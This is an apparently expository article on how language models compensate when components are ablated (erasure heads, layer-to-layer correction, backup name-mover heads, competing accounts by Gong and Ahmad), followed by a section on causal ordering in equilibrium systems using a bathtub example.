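(a · b) / |b|²

The ratio is 1 when the stream contains b in full and 0 when nothing remains along b's direction. When b was the output of one head in the first layer, the ratio rose to about 1 after the head wrote it and stayed there through the second layer. The ratio dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads in the third layer. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the direction opposite to b, and on the median token they removed 91% of it.

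Janiak and colleagues tested whether these six heads were responding to the first head by subtracting its output from the information that the six heads copy, while leaving it in the stream itself. The ratio after the third layer was then 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on the six heads reading the first head's output.

Erasure like this makes direct effects misleading. Given "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom". If we pass the first head's output straight to the final matrix, it appears to favour "bottom" over "top", so the head seems to help. But when Janiak and colleagues fed the head unrelated text, its apparent support for "bottom" hardly changed, so it wasn't using the prompt to work out the answer. On average, the six erasing heads cancelled about 61% of its apparent contribution to the margin between the model's top two predictions.

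If a researcher zeroed this head, the calculation would show a large direct loss and a large amount of self-repair, although most of the head's output never reaches the final layer even in the intact model. Resample ablation should show little self-repair, because the head writes nearly the same thing on any text, and replacing its output with its output from another prompt would barely change its direct contribution.

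All of this evidence comes from one unusual head in one small model. It shows that such heads can exist, but not that they are common in larger models.

### Correction by the next layer

Opposition between whole layers is more widespread. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the combined attention and MLP output that each layer adds to the residual stream. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. If each layer only built on earlier ones, the similarities should be around zero or positive.

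In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers, averaged over about 100,000 tokens of text, was typically between −0.15 and −0.3, and as low as −0.4. For two outputs of equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second layer cancels a fifth of the first layer's output. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and didn't extend to layers further apart. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show it.

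Two random vectors in Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a similarity of −0.2 is stronger than it may sound. Real layers use only some of these dimensions, so Patrawala and colleagues also compared neighbouring layers' outputs on different tokens. These similarities averaged close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

Two layers' outputs might have negative similarity because both layers respond to something earlier, so Patrawala and colleagues tested whether one layer responds to the other. They scaled the first layer's output to between zero and twice its normal size before the next layer read it. The next layer's opposition grew almost in proportion to that output. When they removed the output entirely, the similarity became positive in some layers, mostly early ones, meaning that the next layer wrote partly in the direction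 of the removed output.

Calculating how the next layer's output responds to a small change in each direction of its input shows that the correction is selective. In pairs of neighbouring layers that showed the correction, the most important directions in the first layer's output fell into two groups. When one unit was added along a direction in the larger group, the next layer subtracted about one unit. In the smaller group, the next layer added about another half unit.

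Ablation has opposite effects in the two groups. In the first, the removed layer's output would have disappeared one layer later anyway, so removing it makes almost no difference from then on. In the second, the ablation also removes the reinforcement, so the loss grows from 1 to 1.5 units. These figures come from a linear approximation that is accurate for small changes, so they may be inaccurate for an ablation, which removes a layer's whole output.

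Patrawala and colleagues didn't measure how much of a lost logit this correction restores. The correction can't be necessary for self-repair, because GPT-2 lacks it and still compensates strongly. In the five families that have it, whole-layer ablations probably understate how much a layer writes, especially in the first two-thirds of the network.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate interpretations of a token and that the next layer, which can gather more context, corrects it by removing the wrong ones. In the number 1,808,202, for example, the final "202" might at first be compatible with hundreds, thousands or millions. Consistent with this idea, corrections are more frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends on context, and they increase by about one per token for every extra 1,000 tokens of preceding text. But these are correlations,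 and the researchers say they haven't tested the idea itself.

### Refining a guess layer by layer

Rushing and Nanda propose that the iterative inference hypothesis might explain the backup heads, which loss of opposition doesn't. On this view, the residual stream holds a running estimate of the next token, and each layer reduces the error in that estimate. Many heads in different layers can perform the same task. The first head to detect that the task is needed performs it, and its output also signals to later heads that the task is done.

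If this is right, self-repair needs no special mechanism. Ablating the first head removes both its contribution and the signal in the stream that the work is finished, so a later head does the work instead.

The IOI circuit fits this description well. The name-movers mostly sit in earlier layers than their backups, and on more varied text the backup heads sometimes move names even without ablation. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name-movers read, the backups began to move names. They seem to respond to the same cue as the name-movers and normally receive it only after the name-movers have changed it.

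A second experiment tested whether heads write less when their own output is already present. Rushing and Nanda ran a model, saved one head's output, and ran the model again with that output added to the stream that the head reads. One head in GPT-2 Medium wrote less in the second run, and the reduction was larger when they added three or five times its output. They call such heads self-repressing.

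The evidence from self-repressing heads is weaker than it first seems. There were also self-reinforcing heads, which write more when they read their own output, and heads that appear to mix both behaviours. A copy-suppressing head should be self-repressing too, but for a different reason. Its output lowers the prediction that draws its attention, so adding that output in advance leaves it less to suppress. In addition, a residual stream that contains five times a head's normal output is unlike anything the model produces on real text.

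Other evidence goes against the hypothesis, at least as a general account. The apparent lack of repair for previous-token and induction heads is hard to explain if later heads routinely complete what earlier heads leave undone. Some tasks also need several steps in a fixed order. In the IOI circuit, the heads that steer the name-movers have to act before the name-movers copy a name, so a head in a layer after the name-movers can't take over the steering. Rushing and Nanda conclude that many heads may not work iteratively, in some cases because having several heads repeat a complex task would be too inefficient.

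### Why would training produce self-repair?

McGrath and colleagues point out that the ability to survive an ablation looks like a waste of parameters, because nobody ablates a model's heads while people are using it.

Dropout can't explain why the Chinchilla model compensates, because the model was trained without dropout and without the related methods that skip whole layers at random. McDougall and colleagues also report evidence of copy suppression in models trained without dropout. Dropout might still strengthen compensation in models trained with it. Testing that would require comparing two models that differ only in dropout.

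Correction between neighbouring layers has the opposite association with dropout. Patrawala and colleagues note that GPT-2 and Phi-3, which lack this correction, both include dropout after their attention and MLP layers, and suggest that this may be the reason. That is plausible, because dropout randomly alters the output of either layer during training, so the later layer can't reliably cancel the earlier one's errors. But model families differ in many other ways, and two exceptions out of seven are weak evidence.

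McGrath and colleagues replace the dropout explanation with a conjecture they call "natural dropout". Training changes all the parameters at once, and an update may occasionally break a component. A network that can work without any single component would then lose less performance while the broken one recovers. They also mention, but don't develop, an alternative explanation based on superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap.

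The mechanisms suggest a simpler answer, that most self-repair is a side effect. Model designers include normalization for other reasons, and its contribution to self-repair follows from its arithmetic. Copy suppression improves predictions on ordinary text. Clearing the stream would make room for other information, and correcting the previous layer may remove bad guesses. Each of these would reduce the effect of an ablation even if training had never damaged a component. Rushing and Nanda add that ablation can put a network into states that no real input would produce, and that some apparent repair may be an uninteresting result of this.

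The backup heads fit this answer less easily, because a head that could move names but usually doesn't is closer to what natural dropout would produce. But if these heads move names on other text, that use could explain why training produced them, and their role as backups could again be a side effect.

Patrawala and colleagues examined training checkpoints of three OLMo models. OLMo 7B showed no consistent correction between neighbouring layers 5% of the way through training. It began to appear by 21%, after about half a trillion tokens, then strengthened and spread to more layers. The network therefore learns this behaviour rather than getting it automatically from the architecture. Patrawala and colleagues measured only intact models at each checkpoint, so their results don't show whether the ability to compensate for an ablation develops at the same time.

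Another possible explanation is that normalization causes layers to correct each other. Normalizing a layer's input removes information about the residual stream's length, which determines how much the layer's output will matter. The layer might therefore write too much, and the next layer would cancel the excess. If so, changing the normalization should change the correction. Gemma 2 also normalizes what each attention and MLP layer writes, which should make the stream's length more predictable, but the correction is more pronounced there than in the first Gemma. OLMo 2 normalizes these outputs instead of the inputs, and the correction persists.

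Both of those models still normalize the stream before the final matrix, so they can't be used to measure how much self-repair would remain without the rescaling. That could be measured in a model trained to work with no normalization, whose logits would be exact sums of its components' contributions. Any self-repair in such a model would have to come from components changing their outputs.

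## Does damage switch the compensating components on, or were they already acting?

In the toy circuit, everything other than head A contributed 1.0 to the margin while A was working and 2.4 once A was gone. Suppose one later head, C, accounts for the whole change. C could be a backup that contributes nothing while A works and 1.4 when A is gone, in which case the remaining components contribute 1.0 with or without A. Or C could be an opponent that contributes −1.4 while A works and nothing when A is gone, in which case the remaining components contribute 2.4 with or without A.

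| Run | Margin if C is a backup | Margin if C is an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 2.0 + 0 + 1.0 = 3.0 | 2.0 − 1.4 + 2.4 = 3.0 |
| A removed | 0 + 1.4 + 1.0 = 2.4 | 0 + 0 + 2.4 = 2.4 |
| A removed, C held at its intact output | 0 + 0 + 1.0 = 1.0 | 0 − 1.4 + 2.4 = 1.0 |
| C removed | 2.0 + 0 + 1.0 = 3.0 | 2.0 + 0 + 2.4 = 4.4 |
| Both removed | 0 + 0 + 1.0 = 1.0 | 0 + 0 + 2.4 = 2.4 |

(Each sum lists A, then C, then the rest.)

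Removing A gives the same result in both stories, so A's total effect, direct effect and self-repair are also the same. Holding C at its intact output shows that C's response produces the repair, but the repair is 1.4 in both stories. Only the runs that remove C distinguish the two stories.

The difference matters to someone who wants to disable the behaviour. If C is a backup, they have to remove C as well as A. If C is an opponent, removing it along with A achieves nothing, and removing it alone strengthens the behaviour.

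In July 2026, Gong and colleagues described ablation as activating dormant backups. That October, Ahmad and colleagues argued that ablation activates nothing, and that the apparent repair is the release of an opposition already present in the intact model. Both groups tested their accounts on the name-mover circuit in GPT-2 small.

### Conditional co-ablation

The method that Gong and colleagues propose, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set of components that the researcher already knows about, such as the three name-movers. For every other component u, the researcher measures the effect of removing u twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the known set S:

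effect in the intact model = logits(intact) − logits(u removed)

effect after removing S = logits(S removed) − logits(S and u removed)

score(u) = size(effect after removing S) − size(effect in the intact model)

A component important in both conditions scores about zero. A high score means the component became more important because S was gone.

The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the intact model's own probabilities and averaged over prompts. If vᵢ is the change in token i's logit and pᵢ is that token's probability in the intact model,

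size(v) = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ pᵢ vᵢ

An ablation that lowers every logit by 2 has size zero, because it doesn't change the probabilities. Changes to the logits of tokens with near-zero probability add very little to the size. The researcher can calculate the size without specifying the right answer.

When only two tokens matter, this size is proportional to the square of the change in the margin. In the first toy story, removing C doesn't change the margin while A is present but lowers it by 1.4 after A is gone, so C's score is proportional to 1.4² − 0² = 1.96. In the second, it is proportional to 0² − 1.4² = −1.96. The method therefore ranks backups near the top and opponents near the bottom. That suits a search for backups, but the top of the ranking can't show how much of the repair came from opponents. A head whose effect changes from −0.7 to +0.7 would score zero, although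 it also contributes 1.4 to the repair.

### A backup that looks irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups can't be found by measuring components one at a time in the intact model. In simplified form, their example is a margin of

q + (1 − q) × b

plus a constant. Here q is 1 while the original components work and 0 after their removal, and b is the backup's activation, which is 1 unless someone ablates it. While q is 1, the formula multiplies b by zero. Ablating the backup changes nothing, and neither does nudging it slightly.

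An irrelevant component, one that doesn't appear in the formula, could also have an activation of 1. It would match the backup in activation, derivative (the effect of a slight nudge) and ablation effect, so any score calculated from these three measurements must give the two components the same value. But after the original components are gone, the margin depends entirely on b, and ablating the backup lowers the margin by a full unit.

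The proof covers only these measurements, and other measurements of the intact model can still help identify backups. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name-movers across prompts. This found the known backups almost as well as conditional co-ablation did, without removing anything. Ranking heads by how much they attend to the right name did slightly better, but it requires knowing in advance what a name-mover does.

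### Interactions between components

The interaction between two components is the effect of removing both minus the sum of their separate effects. If C is a backup, removing A lowers the margin by 0.6, removing C has no effect, and removing both lowers it by 2.0, so the interaction is 2.0 − 0.6 − 0 = 1.4. If C is an opponent, removing A lowers the margin by 0.6, removing C raises it by 1.4, and removing both lowers it by 0.6, so the interaction is 0.6 − 0.6 − (−1.4) = 1.4. The interaction therefore measures how much C's contribution depends on A, but not what C contributed before A was removed.

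Testing components in pairs can miss a backup altogether. Split A into two heads, A₁ and A₂, which contribute 1.0 each, and suppose that C steps in with 1.4 only when both are gone. Removing A₁ costs 1.0 whether or not C is there, and so does removing A₂, so C has no interaction with either. Removing A₁ and A₂ together costs 0.6, and removing all three costs 2.0. The three-way interaction is the joint effect minus the three pair effects plus the three single effects:

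2.0 − (0.6 + 1.0 + 1.0) + (1.0 + 1.0 + 0) = 1.4

Gong and colleagues prove that removing a set of components changes another component's effect by the sum of all interactions, of any order, between that component and members of the set. Measuring C's effect before and after removing A₁ and A₂ therefore captures the 1.4 without testing every combination separately.

In GPT-2 small, a version restricted to pairs found the backups nearly as well as conditional co-ablation did, but it needed 567 ablation runs instead of 283.

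### The name-mover circuit

Gong and colleagues gave their method the three name-movers and had it rank the other 141 heads in GPT-2 small. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a ranking puts a randomly chosen one of the eight documented backups above a randomly chosen head from the rest. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Ranking method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
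| Best gradient method on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing each head after the name-movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Comparing the two states identifies backup heads far better than using either state alone. Even so, only four of the eight top-ranked heads are documented backups.

To test whether any damage of similar severity would produce the same ranking, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, damage to the margin and size of effect on the output. With these sets in place of the name-movers, the AUC averaged about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing.

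They also ran the test that separates the toy stories. The intact margin was 2.57:

| Heads removed | Margin | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | 2.29 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 2.27 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 1.27 | 1.30 |

The eight backups were already helping before the name-movers were removed, and their importance more than tripled afterward. Removing the backups from the intact model lowered the margin by 0.30, slightly more than removing the name-movers did. The margin would have stayed the same if the backups had been dormant, and it would have risen if they had been working against it. Once the name-movers were gone, removing the backups lowered the margin by 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02.

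Direct contributions show the same thing. The eight backups added 0.57 to the margin in the intact model and 1.68 after the ablation, a rise of 1.11. The remaining 133 heads went from −0.77 to +0.39, a rise of 1.16. So about half of the attention heads' response came from heads outside the documented backups, which as a group had been reducing the right name's margin. Much of the rise in these heads probably came from the two negative name-movers, whose suppression weakens when the name-movers are gone. Each toy story therefore describes part of the circuit, although the real backups start well above zero.

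When Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers and held the eight backups at their intact outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. They correctly conclude that the backups' response accounts for part of the repair. But the toy circuit shows that this test would have given the same kind of result for opponents.

### Completing the circuit

If backups take over after an ablation, a circuit that leaves them out will respond to that ablation differently from the whole model. Gong and colleagues measure this difference as incompleteness. They remove the name-movers from the full model and from the circuit running alone (with every head outside it mean-ablated), then compare how far the margin falls in each case. The two drops differed by 0.47 for a circuit without backups. Adding the eight top-ranked heads to the circuit reduced the difference to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave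 0.50.

This doesn't show that the method found the right heads. Adding the eight heads with the largest effects in the damaged model reduced the gap further, to 0.18, though only one of them was a documented backup. The researchers also removed the name-movers together with the eight selected heads and compared the result with removing the name-movers and the documented backups. The margins differed by 0.99 on average, compared with 1.24 for random heads, so on this measure the selected heads are only a modestly better substitute for the documented backups. The selected heads did better when the researchers compared the whole distribution over next tokens.

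The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In eleven of twelve combinations of prompt template and removed set, all in GPT-2 small, the score agreed with how much repair each head contributed, but the average rank correlation across the twelve was only 0.12.

In the eight models outside the GPT-2 family, the researchers removed induction heads together with the ten heads that each method ranked highest. The heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did 6.7 times as much damage as random ones, averaged over model families. Those chosen by a gradient method that uses only the intact model did 6.9 times as much. The test also counts damage from heads that were already important in the intact model, so it can't show that removing the induction heads switched any others on.

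### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues object that removing a component gives only one measurement of how the rest of the network responds. One measurement can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion to the damage, so they vary the amount of damage instead.

They do this on their true-or-false task, with pairs of statements that differ in one fact. The one or two neurons that carry more than half of each model's verdict are what they call the core. Suppose that a core neuron has the value 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. The midpoint is 3, and the experimenter can set the neuron to

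3 + 2λ

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value of 5. At λ = 0 it sits at the midpoint, which carries no information about whether the statement is true. At λ = −1 it takes the value from the false statement.

Every standard ablation applies a dose on this scale, but the researcher rarely chooses the dose. Zeroing the neuron in the example gives λ = −1.5, which is past the value for the opposite answer. Mean ablation gives λ = 0 if the neuron's average is 3. But on another pair, where the neuron's values are 4.2 and 3.8, the same replacement gives λ = −5. Resample ablation can land near either end, depending on whether the replacement comes from a true or a false statement. Uneven doses may explain some of the variation in self-repair that Rushing and Nanda found between tokens, although nobody has checked.

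At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured what later parts of the network contribute to the verdict. They studied individual neurons and single directions in the output of heads and MLP layers, and they call all of these "directions". To measure a direction's contribution, they replaced its value with the value it takes on the partner statement when the core is given a matching dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive contribution supports the right verdict, and a negative one opposes it.

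### The affine law

Between λ = 1 and λ = −1, the contributions lie close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ (gamma) is the change in a direction's contribution per unit of the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay if it is positive. The constant, own, is the contribution at λ = 0. The core then has the same value on both statements, so this part must come from information that reaches the direction by other routes. In the intact model λ is 1, so the contribution is own + γ.

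For one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, the fitted line is roughly −1.79 − 1.16λ. The neuron contributes −2.95 in the intact model (λ = 1), −1.79 with the core at the midpoint (λ = 0) and −0.63 with the core fully swapped (λ = −1). Someone who saw this large rise in an ablation study might call the neuron a backup, but it opposes the right verdict throughout. Because it does so even at the midpoint, where the core carries no signal, the core explains only 39% of its opposition in the intact model. That is also the median share across the directions for which the researchers could calculate it.

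Of the 81 directions that the core can influence, 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Opposing directions also turned into supporting ones in the base versions of the models, so instruction tuning didn't create the behaviour. Rescaling by the final normalization explains little of these changes.

They fitted each line to three doses (1, 0 and −1), then tested it on two more, ½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model. That rules out an abrupt jump in the averages, but other shapes predicted the new points better. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments gave about a quarter of the straight line's squared error, and a parabola did better still, so the true response curves slightly. Beyond λ = −1 the response levels off and the law fails.

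Ahmad and colleagues then repeated the experiment on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, with the two name-movers in layer 9 as the core. Of the ten heads they tested in later layers, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 7 in layer 10, the copy-suppression head, had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest. Four of the other six are documented backups, and one is the third name-mover.

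The other negative name-mover, head 10 in layer 11, had a curved response at first. It receives the name-movers' output largely through the copy-suppression head, and its response became straight when the researchers controlled both that head and the core.

Which heads pass depends somewhat on the analysis. Two of those that pass fail if the fit excludes the intact run, and all ten pass if the contribution is calculated differently.

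### Can the weights predict the slopes?

If the coupling exists before any ablation, it should be visible in the trained weights. Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector the core writes into the residual stream with the vectors each later direction uses to read from the stream. Directions with a closer match tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models.

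The match can help you guess, before ablating anything, which components will respond, but it predicts only the order of the slopes and doesn't distinguish counterweights from relays. It also predicts how much a direction contributes in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope, so it may reflect general importance to the verdict.

The weights can't settle the dispute, because they stay the same during an ablation. Whatever a component does afterwards, it does with connections it already had. This is true even of a backup that is completely silent until the damage occurs.

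The main results come from one task, and the researchers read the verdict from a single answer token. They also selected directions by their labels, keeping those that strongly promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake". A component that compensates by changing where later heads attend might have no such label, so the selection would miss it. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays among the selected directions may not hold for the models as a whole.

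### How far do the two accounts conflict?

Suppose that A's removal in the toy circuit corresponds to λ = 0. C could then respond to intermediate doses in at least three ways:

| C's contribution | λ = 1 (intact) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0 (A removed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | −1.4 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Backup that responds gradually | 0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Backup that switches on at λ = 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |

The first row is the line −1.4λ and the second is 1.4 − 1.4λ. Both have a slope of −1.4, so both are counterweights by the definition above. They differ only in own, which is 0 for the opponent and 1.4 for the backup. A component whose own equals −γ contributes nothing in the intact model but still follows the law exactly.

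The dormant backup in the proof by Gong and colleagues is such a component. It contributes 1 − q, a straight line in q with own = 1 and γ = −1. So a straight line with a negative slope is not evidence against dormant backups, because a perfect example of one produces that line.

Some of the measured counterweights contribute almost nothing in the intact model. One direction in an attention head of Llama-3-8B has own = 0.002 and γ = −0.002, and its intact contribution is close to zero on both true and false statements. A neuron in Mistral-7B has much larger values, own = 0.095 and γ = −0.093, but these are averages over true and false statements and could conceal effects that cancel. Other counterweights in Mistral support the verdict in the intact model and support it more once the core's signal is gone. The sign of the slope therefore doesn't establish opposition, although the name "counterweight"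 suggests it.

Ahmad and colleagues infer from the negative slopes in GPT-2 small that the reported backup behavior was only the release of a coupling already active in the intact model. The data support this if "coupling" means that the backups were sensitive to the name-movers before the ablation. But if it means that the backups were suppressing the answer, Gong and colleagues' data contradict it, because removing the eight backups from the intact model lowers the margin.

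The accounts do disagree about switches, and here the evidence favours a gradual response. Gong and colleagues turned the name-movers down in steps of a quarter and measured how much the margin fell, on average, when they also removed one backup:

| Name-mover output removed | Cost of removing a backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

The backups' importance starts at almost half of its final value and rises by 0.014 or 0.015 at every step. These averages show no sign of a threshold, so "dormant" is too strong a word for the backups as a group.

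The papers also seem to disagree about head 6 in layer 10. Gong and colleagues present it as a dormant backup because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they zeroed three name-movers. Ahmad and colleagues swapped the values of two name-movers and measured the total effect instead. They found that the head hardly responded, with a slope of −0.012 that they couldn't distinguish from zero. Either the different interventions or the different measures could explain the conflicting results.

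### An experiment that would separate the accounts

An average over prompts can change gradually even if the backup switches on abruptly on each one. Suppose that C jumps from 0 to 1.4 on every prompt, but at a different dose each time, with the thresholds spread evenly between λ = 1 and λ = 0. The average over prompts is then 1.4 − 1.4λ, the same line a gradual backup would produce. Both groups report averages over many prompts, and the table above also averages over eight heads.

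Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component that had almost no coupling in the intact model and activated only under ablation would contradict their account. They call this genuine gating and say that their results don't rule it out. A researcher could test for it by turning the name-movers down a few per cent at a time, starting from the intact model, and measuring the margin at each step with and without one later head. A head that already opposed the name-movers would lower the margin from the start. If the head were a backup that switched on gradually, its effect would start near zero and rise from the first small step. If it were a backup that switched on abruptly, its effect would stay at zero until the name-movers had been turned down past some threshold.

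The researcher would have to plot these curves separately for each head and prompt, and use the same removed heads, replacement values and measure of contribution throughout. This is not technically difficult, and GPT-2 small takes little compute to run.

Another experiment helps show what the later heads respond to. In Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues compared two interventions on the heads that support the right name. They either ablated these heads completely or left them in place and subtracted their output from what selected later heads read. The copy-suppression heads contributed more to the right name under the second intervention, so they read the missing output directly. The backup heads contributed more after the full ablation, but when they lost only the direct input, their contribution hardly changed or fell slightly.

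The backups in this model therefore seem to respond to something that changes elsewhere in the network when the original heads are ablated. The coupling could still be gradual, because the signal could pass through other components, as it does on its way to head 10 in layer 11 of GPT-2 small. There could also be a switch somewhere along that route. To find the route, a researcher could ablate the original heads and hold the components in between at the outputs they had before the ablation, one at a time and then in groups, until the backups stop responding.

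## How are causes identified in a system that has settled into equilibrium?

Since the 1950s, researchers have studied how to identify causes in systems that settle into equilibrium, like the room with a thermostat. A standard example is a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. If someone widens the drain, more water runs out at first. The water level then falls, which lowers the pressure at the drain, until water leaves only as fast as it comes in. Someone who measured the outflow before the change and again much later would find no difference.

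Three equations describe the tub, in units that keep the numbers simple:

rate of change of depth = inflow − outflow

outflow = K × pressure

pressure = depth

K is the size of the drain. If the inflow is 10 and K is 2, the depth stays at 5, because the outflow is then 2 × 5 = 10. Doubling K to 4 immediately raises the outflow to 4 × 5 = 20. The depth then falls towards 2.5, where the outflow is 4 × 2.5 = 10 again.

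| Time after K doubles | Depth | Outflow |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 5 | 10 |
| 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 3.42 | 13.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.84 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 2.55 | 10.2 |
| Much later | 2.5 | 10 |

Whether the size of the drain affects the outflow therefore depends on when someone looks.

### Equations without a direction

The equation outflow = K × pressure can also be written as pressure = outflow / K, so by itself it doesn't show which variable causes which. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, illustrates this with the gas law, PV = kT, which relates a gas's pressure P, volume V and temperature T. For a gas in a rigid container in a heat bath, the surroundings set the volume and temperature, and these cause the pressure. The same law holds for a gas under a movable piston, but there the surroundings set the temperature and pressure, and these cause the volume.

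In 1953, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, published causal ordering, a method for deriving the direction of causation from a set of equations and a list of the exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the system. The order in which the equations can be solved gives the order of causes. The method uses only which variables appear in each equation, so the exact formulas don't matter. *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks* (2013) emphasizes that the ordering depends on the whole set of equations and that no single equation determines it.

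Causal ordering depends on prior causal assumptions, because the researcher has to choose the exogenous variables. Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020), in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, give the example of a room's temperature and its thermometer's reading, which are equal. If the researcher treats neither as exogenous, the equation doesn't determine which causes the other. If the temperature is exogenous, it causes the reading. Treating the reading as exogenous reverses the direction, which would be realistic only in an odd case, such as someone adjusting the heating to match a broken thermometer.

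The causal ordering also depends on how the researcher writes the equations. In the system x = 1 and y = x + 1, the first equation determines x and the second then determines y, so x causes y. The equations x + y = 3 and y − x = 1 have the same solution, but they must be solved together, so they put neither variable before the other. Iwasaki (1988) therefore requires each equation to represent a separate mechanism, such as a physical law or the working of one part.

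### Two orderings for one bathtub

Simon's procedure, as Iwasaki restates it, finds the smallest groups of equations that contain as many unknowns as equations. It solves these, substitutes the values into the remaining equations, and repeats. A variable's direct causes are the variables solved in earlier rounds that appear in the equations that determine it.

At equilibrium the depth has stopped changing, so inflow and outflow are equal. With the wider drain, the equations are:

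1. inflow = 10
2. K = 4
3. outflow = inflow
4. outflow = K × pressure
5. pressure = depth

Equations 1 and 2 give the inflow and the drain size immediately. Equation 3 then gives an outflow of 10. With the outflow and K known, equation 4 gives a pressure of 2.5, and equation 5 gives a depth of 2.5. The ordering is

inflow → outflow → pressure → depth, with K → pressure

Most people would expect the reverse, with depth causing pressure and pressure causing outflow. The bathtub example began as an objection, which Iwasaki took from Benjamin Kuipers's unpublished 1987 manuscript "The Bathtub Counterexample". Iwasaki replies that the variables in these equations represent the values the tub eventually settles at. Opening the valve further changes the settled pressure and depth but does not change the settled outflow. If the settled outflow depended on the settled pressure, it would have changed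 too.

The familiar ordering returns while the tub is still adjusting. The equation outflow = inflow doesn't hold then, and the rate equation takes its place. At any given moment the depth is whatever earlier flows have left in the tub, so the researcher can treat it as given. Just after K doubles, the solution starts with a depth of 5, which gives a pressure of 5, an outflow of 20, and a rate of change of 10 − 20 = −10. The ordering is now

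depth → pressure → outflow → rate of change of depth

with K → outflow and inflow → rate of change of depth. The rate of change determines the depth a moment later, so this is a feedback loop that runs through time.

The two orderings are compatible. Weinberger points out that the outflow one minute after a change and the outflow ten minutes after it are different variables, so the drain can affect one without affecting the other.

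A researcher who models the tub has to decide which processes are fast and which are slow. Iwasaki describes a simplification for each. If a variable adjusts very quickly, the researcher can set its rate of change to zero and use the resulting equilibrium equation. If it changes very slowly, the researcher can treat it as exogenous, meaning a constant set from outside the model. The depth of a large tub is nearly constant over a few seconds, so it counts as exogenous, but over an hour it depends on the tap and the drain. Weinberger, in *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations*, makes the same point about causal models in general.

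Some combinations of fast and slow responses are inconsistent. Iwasaki shows that inflow and outflow cannot balance quickly while pressure and outflow respond slowly, because they balance only through changes in depth, pressure and outflow. When all three take time to respond, and at different speeds, there are several consistent stages. *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models* (Dash, 2003) found four correct causal orderings for the tub, each for a different time scale. Dash then simulated the tub and gave the data to an algorithm that infers causal structure from statistics. As the time step grew longer, the algorithm recovered the four orderings one after another.

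### Matching equations to variables

Solving by hand works for five equations. Larger systems need an algorithm, and Simon's original version relies on a step that is NP-hard, meaning that no known method performs it quickly in every case. Later researchers found a faster one. Blom and colleagues proved that it always gives the same result as Simon's, and that this result is unique. It has four steps:

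1. Match each equation to one unknown that appears in it, so that every unknown has exactly one equation.
2. Draw an arrow from each equation to its matched unknown, and an arrow into each equation from every other unknown that appears in it.
3. If the arrows form a loop, group everything in the loop into one cluster. Any equation outside a loop forms a cluster with its matched unknown.
4. Add the exogenous variables, with arrows to the clusters whose equations contain them.

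The result is a causal ordering graph. If each cluster's equations have a unique solution, a change to an exogenous variable or an equation can affect only the variables reachable from it by following the arrows.

In the bathtub at equilibrium, the inflow and K are exogenous, which leaves three equations and three unknowns:

| Equation | Unknowns in it | Matched unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Balance: outflow = inflow | outflow | outflow |
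| Drain: outflow = K × pressure | outflow, pressure | pressure |
| Pressure: pressure = depth | pressure, depth | depth |

Only one matching is possible. The balance equation contains a single unknown, the outflow, so it must be matched to outflow. That leaves pressure for the drain equation and depth for the pressure equation. The arrows run in a chain from the balance equation to outflow, then to the drain equation, pressure, the pressure equation and depth. They form no loop, so there are three clusters. K appears only in the drain equation, which determines the pressure, so the arrows from K lead to pressure and depth but not to outflow.

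A small leak changes this. Suppose the tub has a crack that loses water at half the depth, so that the balance equation becomes

outflow + 0.5 × depth = inflow

This equation now has two unknowns. It can be matched to the outflow, as before, or to the depth, in which case the pressure equation is matched to the pressure and the drain equation to the outflow. The arrows run in opposite directions under the two matchings, but in both they form a loop through all three equations. The algorithm therefore puts outflow, pressure and depth in one cluster, whichever matching it starts from. K has an arrow into that cluster, so it can affect all three variables.

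With K = 2, the leaky tub settles at a depth of 4 and sends 8 through the drain and 2 through the crack. Doubling K at first raises the drain's outflow to 16, but the outflow then falls back to 8.89, close to its original value but still above it.

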